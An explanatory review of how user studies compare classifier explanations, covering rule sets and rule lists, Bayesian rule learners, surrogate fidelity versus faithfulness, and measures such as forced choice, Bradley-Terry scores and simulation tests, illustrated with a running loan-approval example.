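# Human comparisons of classifier explanations: what user studies measure and whether preference indicates faithfulness

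## What is being explained, and what can be good about an explanation?

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It might label an email as spam or not spam, or a tumour as benign or malignant. Most classifiers today are learned from past examples, and many are too large for anyone to follow. Researchers have therefore developed ways to explain a classifier's outputs, and they often test these explanations on people. In a typical test, participants see two or more competing explanations, and the researchers record which one they prefer, understand faster or use better. People want several different things from explanations, and what such a comparison shows depends on what the explanation is for.

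Suppose a lender's classifier receives four facts about each applicant (income, missed payments, years in the current job and postcode) and either approves or refuses the loan. The lender's staff don't know that the output depends on the postcode alone. The classifier approves everyone in the northern district of the city and refuses everyone in the southern district. Burkart and Huber (2020) observe in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* that an applicant who gets the loan will probably never ask for a detailed explanation, while one who does not will want the reasons. The system's developers want to know which features the model relies on so that they can correct it.

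Suppose the lender's model is a neural network with many thousands of numerical weights. The model is then a black box, meaning that a person cannot follow its workings by reading it, even though its behaviour is very simple. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to read directly. The boundary between the two is loose. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023) point out in *No silver bullet* that the popular term "interpretable model" has no rigorous definition. Lipton (2016) argues in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that an unwieldy list of rules is no easier to interpret than a deep neural network, so a rule-based model is interpretable only if its rules are few and short.

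### Rules that a person can read

The lender could have used an interpretable model from the start. Here are three rules for granting loans, written in two ways.

| Rule set | Rule list |
|---|---|
| If there are missed payments, refuse | If there are missed payments, refuse |
| If income is at least £30,000, approve | Else if income is at least £30,000, approve |
| If years in job are at least 5, approve | Else if years in job are at least 5, approve |
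| (If no rule applies, refuse) | Else refuse |

The left column is a rule set, or decision set, made up of unordered if-then rules that a person can read individually. The right column is a rule list, or decision list, made up of ordered if-then-else rules, where each applies only if all earlier ones failed. The columns have almost the same wording, but the third line means something different in each. In the set, five years in a job is a reason for approval whatever else is true. In the list, the third rule covers only applicants who have no missed payments, earn less than £30,000 and have held their job for five years. This hidden dependence is the main objection to lists in *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016), since the reader has to remember more failed conditions with each rule.

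A problem particular to rule sets is that their rules can conflict or leave a case uncovered. An applicant with a missed payment and an income of £50,000 satisfies two rules with opposite outputs, and someone else may satisfy none. Lakkaraju and colleagues handle the first case with a tie-breaking procedure and the second with a default class. On their data sets, one of these fallbacks was used between 14% and 22% of the time. Their learning method also penalises overlap between rules, but it counts overlap only on the recorded cases. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev note that rules can therefore still conflict on inputs absent from the data.

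Even a correct reading of a list can produce a reason with unnecessary conditions. Suppose an applicant has no missed payments, an income of £24,000 and six years in her job. Reading down the list gives three conditions for her approval, but the income condition is unnecessary because the second rule would approve her if her income rose above £30,000. Having no missed payments and six years in the job is sufficient. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev argue that the reasons people obtain by inspecting such models often include surplus conditions, and that a program should compute the minimal reason for them.

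Several of the rule models in the studies are called "Bayesian" because of how the computer picks the rules. An enormous number of rule lists could fit the same loan records more or less well, so there must be some way to choose among them. A Bayesian learner starts from a prior, the probability it assigns to each possible list before using the data. It then multiplies this prior by the likelihood, a measure of how well the list fits the records, and favours lists with a high product. In the Bayesian Rule Lists of *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis* (Letham, Rudin and colleagues, 2015), the prior gives more probability to lists with few rules and few conditions in each rule. The user sets two numbers, λ for roughly how many rules to expect and η for roughly how many conditions per rule.

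The prior on the list's length is a Poisson distribution, so a length of m has probability proportional to λ^m/m!. With λ set to 3, a list of three rules is about 28 times as probable as a list of eight before any data come in. A longer list can still end up more probable if it fits the data enough better to make up the difference. Letham and colleagues give an example list for Titanic passengers, with three rules and a default. Its first rule gives adult males a 21% chance of survival, with an interval of 19% to 23%. Each line gives a probability where an ordinary rule list would give only a class.

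Wang, Rudin and colleagues (2017), in *A Bayesian Framework for Learning Rule Sets for Interpretable Classification*, apply the same idea to rule sets. An earlier version of that work, *Or's of And's for Interpretable Classification, with Application to Context-Aware Recommender Systems* (Wang, Rudin and colleagues, 2015), cautions that enough data can overwhelm the prior. Each additional loan record gives the fit more weight while the prior stays as the user set it, so a user who asks for three rules may not get three. The prior also builds in the designers' assumption that people find short rules easier, which they did not test on anyone.

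### Explanations added after training

The lender may not want to give up its neural network, particularly if the network predicts repayment well. It can then use a post-hoc explanation, an account of a trained model's outputs produced after training by a separate method. Lipton notes that one can interpret an opaque model this way without losing any of its predictive power, but that the interpretation need not reveal how the model works.

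One common form of explanation is the feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by its contribution to the output. For text or images it usually appears as a heat-map, with the high-scoring words or regions in stronger colours. For the applicant on £24,000, whom the network refuses because she lives in the south, an attribution might give income −0.7, postcode −0.2, missed payments 0 and years in job +0.1, where a minus sign marks a feature that pushes towards refusal. These scores are wrong, because changing her postcode would reverse the output and changing her income would not affect it. A correct attribution would put all the weight on the postcode. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat heat-maps as claims about which parts of the input matter, which researchers can check by erasing the supposedly important parts and running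 the model again.

The other form is the surrogate, a simple model trained to imitate a black box and shown in its place. It is trained like any classifier, but on the black box's outputs instead of the borrowers' actual outcomes. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* describes an early example, TREPAN, which turns a neural network into a decision tree, a branching sequence of simple tests. TREPAN generates inputs, runs the network on them and grows the tree from the results. Because it can query the network without limit, it never runs short of examples, even deep in the tree. This kind of surrogate is global, meaning that it imitates the whole black box. Burkart and Huber distinguish it from a local surrogate, which imitates the black box only for inputs close to one case and so explains one applicant's refusal at a time. Rule sets and rule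 lists can also be surrogates, so the same three rules may be either the model itself or an approximation of it.

Rudin considers that difference decisive. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that explaining black boxes in fields such as criminal justice and healthcare is likely to perpetuate bad practice, and that designers should build interpretable models instead. If the lender actually used the three rules above, an applicant who read them would be reading the decision procedure. Jacovi and Goldberg, however, treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that somebody has to verify. They give the example of attention, a mechanism by which some neural networks weight the parts of a text. Some researchers treated these weights as a built-in explanation until others cast doubt on whether they reflect the network's reasoning.

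### Agreement with the model, and agreement for the right reason

How good is a surrogate? The usual measure is fidelity, the share of inputs on which a surrogate gives the same output as the model it explains. Write f for the model, E for the surrogate and N for the number of inputs x in the test:

Fidelity = (1/N) Σ 1[E(x) = f(x)]

The term 1[E(x) = f(x)] equals 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 when they differ, so the formula counts agreements and divides by the number of cases. Suppose a post-hoc method produces a surrogate for the lender's network that approves applicants with incomes of at least £30,000 and refuses the rest. The lender tries it on 100 applicants, 50 from each district. Incomes are higher in the north.

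| | Income at least £30,000 (surrogate approves) | Income below £30,000 (surrogate refuses) |
|---|---|---|
| Northern district (network approves) | 45 | 5 |
| Southern district (network refuses) | 5 | 45 |

The surrogate and the network agree on 45 + 45 = 90 applicants, so fidelity is 90%, even though income plays no part in the network's output. The surrogate does well only because income and postcode are correlated in this city. Fidelity always depends on the inputs used to measure it. If the lender had tested the surrogate only on the 90 applicants in the two large cells, fidelity would have been 100% and the reason just as wrong. In a city where half the residents of each district earned more than £30,000, fidelity would fall to 50%, the same as tossing a coin would achieve on average.

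Fidelity also differs from accuracy, the share of inputs on which a model's output is correct. Craven and Shavlik reported the two separately for their trees. Suppose the lender learned which of the 100 applicants would repay, and the network and surrogate were both right about 72 of the 90 on whom they agree. Exactly one of them is right about each of the other ten. If the surrogate is right about seven of those ten, its accuracy is 79% and the network's is 75%. The income rule would then predict repayment better than the network does, but it would still be a false account of why the network refused anybody.

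According to Jacovi and Goldberg, researchers who use fidelity as evidence about reasoning assume, often without saying so, that two models give the same outputs if and only if they reason in the same way. The loan example contradicts this assumption. DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence, notes in its guide to evaluation measures that a surrogate can match a black box without the same underlying reasoning. It therefore recommends also checking "internal fidelity", for instance by computing feature attributions for both models and comparing the top features. In the loan example, this comparison would show no overlap, because the network's top feature is postcode and the surrogate's is income.

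### Faithful, plausible, comprehensible

The income rule lacks faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the model's output. We can see this in the loan example because the example stipulates how the network behaves, but nobody starts with that knowledge of a real black box. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that researchers assess faithfulness through proxies because they cannot observe the decision process directly, and that these proxies rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

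The income rule is highly plausible, where plausibility is the degree to which an explanation convinces the people who read it. A refused applicant who hears that she earns too little will probably believe it, because lenders are supposed to care about income, and she may believe it more readily than the truth about her postcode. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility independently of whether the explanation is faithful or the model was correct. Plausibility and faithfulness diverge most easily when a method learns from human approval. Jacovi and Goldberg mention systems that train a text generator on explanations written by people. The output will sound right, but nothing in the training ties it to the model's reasoning, which is one reason they call for researchers to evaluate the two qualities separately. Lipton compares such misleading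 explanations to hiring and college admissions, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

The loan applicant is harmed if she finds a job that pays £35,000 and applies again from the same address, only for the network to refuse her again.

A third quality is comprehensibility, or how quickly and correctly people can read and apply an explanation. The income rule also does well here because it is only one line long. A list of every postcode in the city, in no particular order, with "approve" or "refuse" beside each would be perfectly faithful, but hardly anyone could find the pattern in it. The sentence "the model approves the northern district and refuses the southern one" is just as faithful and far easier to use. Burkart and Huber, following older work by Kass and Finin, likewise treat persuasiveness and comprehensibility as separate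 criteria. Designers often use counts as a proxy for comprehensibility. Craven and Shavlik found it "problematic to measure" and counted the nodes and symbols in their trees instead, while Lakkaraju and colleagues count rules, conditions and overlaps when they learn a rule set. These counts are sensible guesses about what people can understand, but designers still need to test them with readers.

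A study with human participants can measure plausibility and comprehensibility fairly directly, but faithfulness is a relation between the explanation and the model, and participants usually see only the explanation. It therefore matters in every study in this field what the researchers scored the participants' answers against. Suppose a participant has read the income rule and then considers a southern applicant who earns £35,000. If the researchers ask whether he likes the rule, he is reporting his own taste and cannot be wrong. If they ask what the rule implies for this applicant, they score him against the explanation's text, and "approve" is correct. If they ask what the lender's network will do, they score him against the model's behaviour, and "approve" is a mistake. If they ask whether the lender should expect its money back, they score him against the outcome of a real task, which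 neither the rule nor the network determines.

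## How do researchers compare explanations, and what does each measure record?

Researchers score participants' answers against an answer key, and that key differs from one measure to the next. Two research teams can therefore both report that people "understood" an explanation and mean quite different things.

### Choices and ratings

The simplest method is to show people two explanations and ask which is better. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call this binary forced choice and regard it as a way to quantify face validity, that is, whether an explanation looks right at first sight.

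In *Concept Induction using LLMs*, Barua, Widmer and Hitzler (2024) used forced choice to compare explanations from people, the language model GPT-4 and ECII, a program that searches a hierarchy of Wikipedia categories. Each explanation was a list of seven concepts, such as "supermarket" or "cash register". Participants saw two lists and two groups of eight photographs, each group showing one kind of scene, and chose the list that better captured what the first group had and the second lacked. The researchers excluded inattentive participants, leaving 265, who each made 45 choices.

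| Comparison | Choices for the first | Choices for the second | Share for the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lists against ECII | 3,282 | 693 | 83% |
| Human lists against GPT-4 | 2,762 | 1,213 | 69% |
| GPT-4 against ECII | 2,514 | 1,461 | 63% |

Barua and colleagues asked for the more accurate list, but they had no separate record of which list was more accurate, so they could not check whether any choice was correct. The choices also do not show how a classifier sorted the photographs, because the human raters had worked from the photographs and the two programs from tags naming the objects in them.

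With three or more competitors, researchers often turn such choices into a single score for each. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each explanation i a score sᵢ, and the probability that a participant prefers i to j is:

P(i beats j) = e^sᵢ / (e^sᵢ + e^sⱼ)

The probability that i beats j, divided by the probability that j beats i, is e^(sᵢ − sⱼ), the odds in favour of i. A 75% preference means odds of three to one, so the gap between the scores is ln 3, or about 1.1. A 90% preference means odds of nine to one and a gap of about 2.2. The gap therefore grows as much from 75% to 90% as it does from 50% to 75%. The probabilities depend only on the gaps, so researchers usually fix one competitor's score at zero.

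The model assumes that a single scale can account for all the choices, which can be roughly checked against the table. The human lists lead GPT-4's by ln(2,762/1,213), or 0.82, and GPT-4's lead ECII's by ln(2,514/1,461), or 0.54. If one scale fits, the human lists should lead ECII's by about 1.4 and be preferred 80% of the time. They were preferred 83% of the time, so one scale fits fairly well. Barua and colleagues fitted the model separately to each of their 45 pairs of photograph groups and got average scores of 1.77 for the human lists and 0.72 for GPT-4's, with ECII's at zero. All such scores are relative, so an explanation can win 75% of the choices even when both explanations in the pair are useless.

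Some studies need to measure preference itself. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) applies the Bradley-Terry model to recourse, meaning the changes a person could make to get a different output. Participants chose which changes they would rather carry out, and the researchers used the negative of each feature's score to measure how burdensome that feature is to change. A refused loan applicant can't be mistaken about preferring to change jobs rather than move house. *Discrete Subgraph Sampling for Interpretable Graph based Visual Question Answering* (2024) instead uses people's preferences to test two automatic metrics. Sixty participants each made 18 choices between explanations, with ties counting for a sixth. The metrics ranked the explanation methods in the same order as the Bradley-Terry scores, which supports them as predictors of what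 people like.

On rating scales, participants rate one explanation at a time. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, had participants rate each explanation from 1 (very easy to use) to 5 (very hard to use) before telling them whether they had answered a question about it correctly. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used a seven-point scale for the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" Although the question is about the model, the ratings record participants' opinions, because they weren't checked against a correct answer. One person's 6 may also be another's 4, so Hase and Bansal repeated their analysis after adjusting the ratings for how each person used the scale.

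### Questions about the explanation's text

Lage and colleagues also asked questions that had right answers. They wrote rule sets by hand to describe invented aliens' tastes in food or responses to medicines, so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. In simulation questions, participants used the rules to recommend a food or a drug. In verification questions, they checked whether a given recommendation fitted the rules. In counterfactual questions, they decided whether changing one fact about the alien would change that result. The researchers recorded accuracy and response time, which both measure how comprehensible the rules were. They scored answers against the displayed rules, because there was no classifier behind them. Lakkaraju and colleagues also scored answers this way when they compared rule sets with rule lists.

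"Simulation" here means applying the rule set, but other researchers use the word for predicting what a model will do. The two tasks are the same if the rule set is the model, but they differ if it is a surrogate. A participant who applied the income rule perfectly to the lender's 100 applicants would score 100% against the text of the rule and 90%, which is the rule's fidelity, against the network.

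### Predicting the model's output

Simulatability is how well people can predict a model's outputs after seeing its explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed two tests of it. In forward simulation, participants see an input and an explanation and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, its output and an explanation, and work out what change to the input would produce a different output. Hase and Bansal made the second test easier to run at scale by giving participants inputs that had already been edited and asking them to predict the new outputs.

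Forward simulation in its original form is often trivial, because many explanations reveal the model's output. LIME, a widely used feature-attribution method, comes with the model's predicted probability. Hase and Bansal therefore kept the explained examples separate from the test examples. Their participants studied 16 inputs with the true labels and the model's outputs, and then predicted the outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. The change between the two rounds of predictions measured the effect of the explanations.

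Some participants had trouble remembering what they had learned by the time they had to use it. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues also hid the explanations during the test, but let participants consult earlier examples. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) treat hiding explanations during the test as a general rule for simulation experiments, including their own, in which language models replace human participants.

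How researchers calculate the gain in participants' accuracy can affect which explanation method ranks higher. Hase and Bansal subtract the accuracy without explanations from the accuracy with them. Colin and colleagues divide the accuracy with explanations by the accuracy without them, then combine the ratios over several amounts of training. If one method raises accuracy from 60% to 75%, the gain is 15 points and the ratio is 1.25. If another raises it from 80% to 96%, the gain is 16 points and the ratio is 1.2. The second method therefore ranks higher by subtraction but lower by division.

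A simulation score depends on both faithfulness and comprehensibility. As Colin and colleagues point out, people predict wrongly when an explanation is easy to follow but inaccurate, or accurate but too hard to follow. An inaccurate explanation can still score well on ordinary inputs, as the income rule does at 90%. Edited inputs are a harder test. Moving an applicant's income across £30,000 changes only the rule's output, and moving her to the other district changes only the network's. After either edit, the rule disagrees with the network about the 90 applicants on whom they used to agree and agrees about the other ten, so the score of a participant who relied on the rule would fall from 90% to 10%.

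The result depends on how researchers edit the inputs. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, studied explanations that language models give for their own answers. They edited the questions in several ways and found that the benefit of the explanations depended strongly on the kind of edit. Participants can also simply repeat the output they saw for the original input. Hase and Bansal guarded against this by choosing edits that each had an even chance of changing the output.

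### When participants already know the right answer

People in a simulation test may give the correct answer instead of the one they expect from the model, and they score higher this way when the classifier is more accurate. Suppose a classifier labels tumour scans as benign or malignant with 90% accuracy, and a doctor always diagnoses them correctly. If she ignores the classifier and gives the true diagnosis for 100 ordinary scans, she matches it on the 90 it got right. She scores 90% without an explanation, so an explanation could add at most ten points. If the researchers instead choose 50 scans that the classifier got right and 50 that it got wrong, she scores 50%, the same as random guessing would on average.

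Participants who know less than the doctor cause the same trouble. Write c for the share of test cases on which the classifier is right, and h for the participant's own accuracy. With two classes, a participant who gives his own opinion matches the classifier when both are right or both are wrong. If his mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's, his expected score is:

ch + (1 − c)(1 − h)

With c at 0.9, raising h from 0.8 to 0.9 raises this score from 74% to 82%. An explanation that raised h this much by teaching people about tumours, but not about the classifier, would therefore appear to improve simulation by eight percentage points. With c at 0.5, the formula gives 50% whatever h is.

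Hase and Bansal balanced their test inputs, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs for each class, and checked that participants knew this. Their main classifiers were 81% accurate on film reviews and 83% accurate on census-style records, so on ordinary inputs a participant who always gave the true label would have predicted the classifier's output about that often. On the balanced tests, participants still averaged 63% and 71% before they saw any explanation, so a no-explanation baseline is still needed. Hong and Roth instead told participants to predict the answer of a "robot" and not to state their own belief, which works only to the extent that participants comply.

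Balancing also makes the test less like ordinary use. The doctor would see errors in one scan out of ten at work but in half the scans in the experiment, so her score would not estimate how often she could predict the classifier's output in her clinic.

### Scoring against a real task

Other studies give participants a task that explanations are supposed to help with, such as choosing the better of two classifiers. The lender could show its staff explanations from two networks, ask which network to use, and check their choices against each network's accuracy on past borrowers. Another task is finding errors. Colin and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants saw four outputs for the same case, each with its own explanation, and had to pick the correct output. Answers are scored against the true label, and a participant can succeed without knowing how the model works.

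The third task is making decisions. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) used a working fraud-prevention system for an online retailer, in which analysts accept or decline the payments that the model is unsure about. It compared the decisions analysts made with the payment data alone, with the data and the model's risk score, and with the data, the score and an explanation. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML* (2022) tested the same explanation methods in the same setting with a modified experiment and reached very different conclusions, finding that the explanations did not improve the analysts' performance. One possible reason is that analysts only saw payments on which the model was less confident, where an explanation of its score may not help much. The later study also recommends scoring decisions by the business's own objectives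 as well as counting right and wrong ones, since a missed fraud of £2,000 costs a retailer more than one of £20.

Giving people a real task is the most direct test of whether an explanation is useful, but an unfaithful explanation can also improve their performance. A loan officer who followed the income rule, believing it was the network's reasoning, would make better decisions than the network despite being wrong about how it works.

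### Who sees which explanation, and against what competitor?

In a within-subject design, each participant works under every condition, as when Hase and Bansal's participants predicted outputs before and after seeing explanations. Because each person is compared with themselves, differences in ability matter less and the study needs fewer participants. The drawback is that participants may improve with practice. Colin and colleagues object that Hase and Bansal's participants always saw the examples without explanations first, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the same examples twice. Reversing the order for half the participants would not fully solve this, since people who have read an explanation can't forget it before the round without one.

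In a between-subject design, each participant works under one condition. Colin and colleagues ran their study of 1,150 people this way, with about 30 in each condition for each set of images. This design let them test a new method later on new participants and compare it with the earlier results. It needs larger groups, because differences between people add noise. Within-subject studies can be imprecise too. Hase and Bansal collected over 2,100 predictions from 32 students, but the margins of error on the methods' effects ranged from about ±8 to ±13 points.

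The meaning of a win also depends on what the explanation is compared with. Comparing it with no explanation shows whether it helps, but not why. Participants may do better because they learn about the model or merely because they pay more attention when there is more to look at. Comparing it with a placebo separates these possibilities. A placebic explanation is worded like an explanation but carries no information about the output, such as "the network refused this application because its score was too low". Some researchers use such statements to see whether people respond to the form alone. Colin and colleagues included a similar control, a heat-map that marked visually striking parts of the image regardless of how the classifier had processed it.

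A random explanation has the usual format but arbitrary content. Barua and colleagues added five questions with lists of random words to catch inattentive participants, and dropped anyone who failed more than one. Beating a random list is easy, so this comparison is better suited to checking the participants than to judging the explanation.

Researchers choosing between methods usually compare one explanation with another, but both may be no better than no explanation. Lage and colleagues add that such comparisons rarely identify which property of the better explanation made the difference. For real tasks, Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend a more demanding comparison, with explanations written by people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found many studies that compared the new method with something obviously worse,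 such as an explanation with grammatical errors or logical flaws. Other studies only asked participants a yes-or-no question about whether they thought the method was explainable.

### How often do researchers test explanations on people?

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into three levels. Application-grounded evaluation has real users do real tasks, as in the fraud studies. Human-grounded evaluation uses simplified tasks that lay people can do, so it is cheaper and easier to control. Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a computed measure, such as fidelity or the number of rules. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this last level most appropriate when people have already tested that kind of explanation, though it may also suit immature methods or cases where human experiments would be unethical.

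Studies at the same level of evaluation can measure different things. Forced choice and forward simulation are both human-grounded, but forced choice records which explanation people prefer, while forward simulation compares people's answers with the model's. A study that asks fraud analysts which of two explanations they prefer still measures preference, even though the analysts are real users.

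Tests at the top level are rare. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) examined 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these, 22% included a user study, and only 23% of those user studies involved domain experts, which comes to about 16 papers. A third of the 312 papers offered only selected examples. The share with a user study stayed at around 20% over the period, while the use of automatic measures grew.

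In a much broader search, Suh and colleagues worked with a librarian to collect 18,254 papers on explainability, then searched titles and abstracts for signs of testing with people. This left 253 papers, of which 237 were on topic, and 128 of these reported testing their method on people. That is 54% of the on-topic papers and 0.7% of the whole collection. The 0.7% is probably too low, because the search looked for words such as "user" or "human" just before words such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview", and did not include the common phrase "user study". *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of 97 papers that tested explanations on people, did search for that phrase. Suh and colleagues note that even if their figure were ten times too small, the true share would be only 7%.

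The most recent count comes from *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to answer a fixed set of questions about 617 explainability papers from three major machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these papers, 11% included a user study and 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness. The percentages are approximate, because the researchers checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. The count also excludes conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. Moshkovitz and colleagues separately surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Four had run a user study, and 15 said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

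## Which rule-based and Bayesian models do people understand best?

Three experiments have compared rule sets with rule lists, and in all three people read the sets more accurately. But the researchers in each experiment were testing their own rule-set method, and the sets and lists differed in content as well as form. When rules only approximate another model, people can read them correctly and still be wrong about that model.

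### Rule sets against rule lists

Lakkaraju and colleagues recruited 47 students from a Stanford data mining course, all of whom already knew how if-then-else statements work. Each student saw either a rule set from the researchers' own method or a rule list from the Bayesian method of Letham and colleagues. Both methods had learned from the records of about 150,000 patients, each with one of six diseases.

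Every student answered ten true-or-false questions. In one example, a patient smokes and has a respiratory illness, and the student must say whether the patient is certain to have lung cancer. The answer is no, because the relevant rule also requires the patient to be at least 50. The students also wrote two short descriptions, each explaining which patients the rules assign to a particular disease. Two evaluators marked every description right or wrong, and the researchers dropped those on which the evaluators disagreed.

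| | Rule set | Bayesian rule list |
|---|---|---|
| True-or-false answers that were correct | 97% | 82% |
| Time per true-or-false question | 28 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Descriptions that were correct | 81% | 17% |
| Time per correct description | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |
| Words per correct description | 31 | 121 |

The standard errors on the true-or-false scores are one and two percentage points, so that gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap for descriptions is much wider. The paper's introduction describes it as "three times more accurate", but 81% is nearly five times 17%.

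A class is hard to describe from a list because each rule implicitly depends on the rules above it. In an example list from the paper, the fourth rule assigns patients with headaches and dizziness to depression. A correct description of the depression patients has to exclude anyone the earlier rules assigned to lung cancer or diabetes. Students often left out such exclusions. Some mentioned other diseases in the description, writing for instance that a patient without lung cancer probably has depression. Students who read the set made simpler mistakes, such as describing only one of several rules for a disease or overlooking a condition.

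Strict marking partly explains the 17%. In the loan list from earlier, the lender refuses anyone with missed payments and then approves anyone else who earns at least £30,000. A student who wrote "the lender approves people who earn at least £30,000" would get no credit. Yet if one in ten of those earners had missed payments, the student's description would still give the right decision for the other nine. Students who failed to describe the list correctly may therefore have understood much of what it does.

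The times and word counts are weaker evidence than they look, because they cover only correct descriptions. The 47 students wrote 94 descriptions, and the evaluators agreed on 89.36% of them, which is 84. If half of those came from each group, readers of the list wrote only about seven correct descriptions, and the figures of 397 seconds and 121 words come from those seven. A correct description of a list also has to include the exclusions, which makes it longer. Students who forgot the exclusions probably finished sooner, but their times were left out.

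### Did the form make the difference?

The students given the list and those given the set read about different classifiers. The set covered all six diseases, but the list had no rule for leukaemia or myelofibrosis, the two rare blood cancers among them. Because the two methods had learned different rules, the same question could also have different answers for the set and the list.

The list was probably also shorter than the set. The set had 12 rules with an average of 3.2 conditions, or about 38 conditions in total. Lakkaraju and colleagues report an average of 8.5 conditions for the list's 11 rules, but for each rule they also count the conditions of every rule above it. If all 11 rules were equally long, this running total would average six times the length of a single rule, so each rule would have about 1.4 conditions of its own, and the whole list about 16. The list's readers had fewer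 diseases to deal with and probably less to read, but they still made more mistakes. This makes it more likely that the "else" structure caused the extra mistakes, but it doesn't prove it.

A cleaner test would present one classifier in both forms. The loan list can become a rule set that gives every applicant the same output:

- If there are missed payments, refuse.
- If there are no missed payments and income is at least £30,000, approve.
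- If there are no missed payments and years in job are at least 5, approve.
- (If no rule applies, refuse.)

The set now needs five conditions, while the list needed three, because each approval rule must include its own condition that there are no missed payments. An experiment would have to test whether people find the extra words easier to follow than the list's hidden dependence between rules. Researchers can control such differences by writing the rules by hand, as in the experiments on rule length.

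The same rules could also appear as a table or a tree, so finding that people understand sets better than lists doesn't show that sets are the easiest format. A decision table gives the output for each combination of facts, so three yes-or-no facts need up to eight rows. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans and colleagues, 2011) compares these formats.

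The 2016 study also scored its students against the rules, not against the patients' actual diseases, which the rules predicted poorly. A standard measure of a classifier is how often it ranks a random patient with a disease above a random patient without it. On the medical records, the rule set did this 61% of the time and the list 59%, while a coin toss would achieve 50%. A student who understood either model perfectly would therefore still have little idea which patients had which diseases.

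### Five rule learners and 66 students

*Multi-Value Rule Sets* (Wang, 2017) tested more methods on a simpler task. The paper introduces MARS, a Bayesian method whose rules can list several values in one condition. In one of its examples, a single MARS rule with two conditions covers people who live in California, Texas, Arizona or Oregon and are married or divorced. Ordinary rules allow only one value per condition, so covering the same people would take eight rules, one for each combination of state and marital status.

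Wang invited 70 undergraduates who were a few weeks into a machine learning course, and 66 passed a screening question about rules. Each student then used one model from each of five learning methods to predict whether two credit card customers would default. The methods were MARS, the earlier Bayesian Rule Sets, a Bayesian method for rule lists, and two older methods designed mainly for predictive accuracy, Ripper and CBA.

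| Learner | Conditions in the model | Features used | Accuracy on customers | How well students applied it | Students' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARS | 10 | 5 | 82% | among the two best | shortest |
| Bayesian Rule Sets | 17 | 8 | 81% | among the two best | slightly longer |
| Bayesian rule lists | 15 | 10 | 82% | worst | third shortest |
| Ripper | 23 | 12 | 82% | in between | over twice that of MARS |
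| CBA | 35 | 6 | 80% | in between | over twice that of MARS |

The Bayesian list came last even though it had fewer than half as many conditions as CBA and fewer than the Bayesian rule set that came near the top. Ranking the models by number of conditions would therefore have given a different order. Counting conditions also makes MARS look simpler than it is, because a condition that names four states counts as one but takes longer to read than a condition that names one.

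Wang suggests that the list did worst because an "else-if" connects its rules, while the other four models were unordered. This fits the 2016 result, but it is surprising because Wang's task should suit a list. To classify one customer, the reader only has to work down the rules and stop at the first one that applies, without describing a whole class or tracking exclusions.

But order may not fully explain why the Bayesian list did worse than CBA and Ripper, because the CBA and Ripper models the students saw may also have been ordered. Lakkaraju and colleagues treat CBA as a method that produces if-then-else rules, and Wang cites Ripper's original paper among the ordered methods in the introduction to the same article.

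The two best models, MARS and Bayesian Rule Sets, have another advantage over the list. All the rules in each model predict the same class, such as "will default", and anyone whom no rule covers goes into the other class. A reader can therefore check the rules in any order without finding two that conflict. Not every rule set has this advantage. The 2016 rule set had rules for six diseases, so its rules could conflict.

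With two questions per student, each learner's score is based on 132 predictions. If students were right about 85% of the time, each score would have a margin of error of roughly six points, so small differences between learners could be due to chance. Wang also led the work on Bayesian Rule Sets, so the two best-scoring methods came from the researcher who ran the test.

The three Bayesian learners have priors that favour small models, and students got through all three faster than Ripper and CBA. However, the three included the worst model for accuracy as well as the two best, so a prior can keep a model short without making its form easy to read.

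### A typical example instead of a rule

Some Bayesian models use examples as explanations. *The Bayesian Case Model* (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2015) describes a method that sorts data into groups without predefined groups to follow. It represents each group by a prototype, the real case that best typifies it, and by the features that matter most for membership. In a collection of recipes, it found a group whose prototype was a generic chilli recipe and whose defining ingredients were beer, chilli powder and tomato.

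The researchers compared the Bayesian Case Model with a topic model, a common method that describes each group by how probable each ingredient is. They showed 24 participants the ingredients of a recipe, without its name, and asked them to assign the recipe to one of four to six groups. Participants saw each group as either the ingredients of its prototype, for the Bayesian Case Model, or an equally long list of the topic's most probable ingredients, for the topic model. Each participant classified eight recipes with each method, and half started with the topic model.

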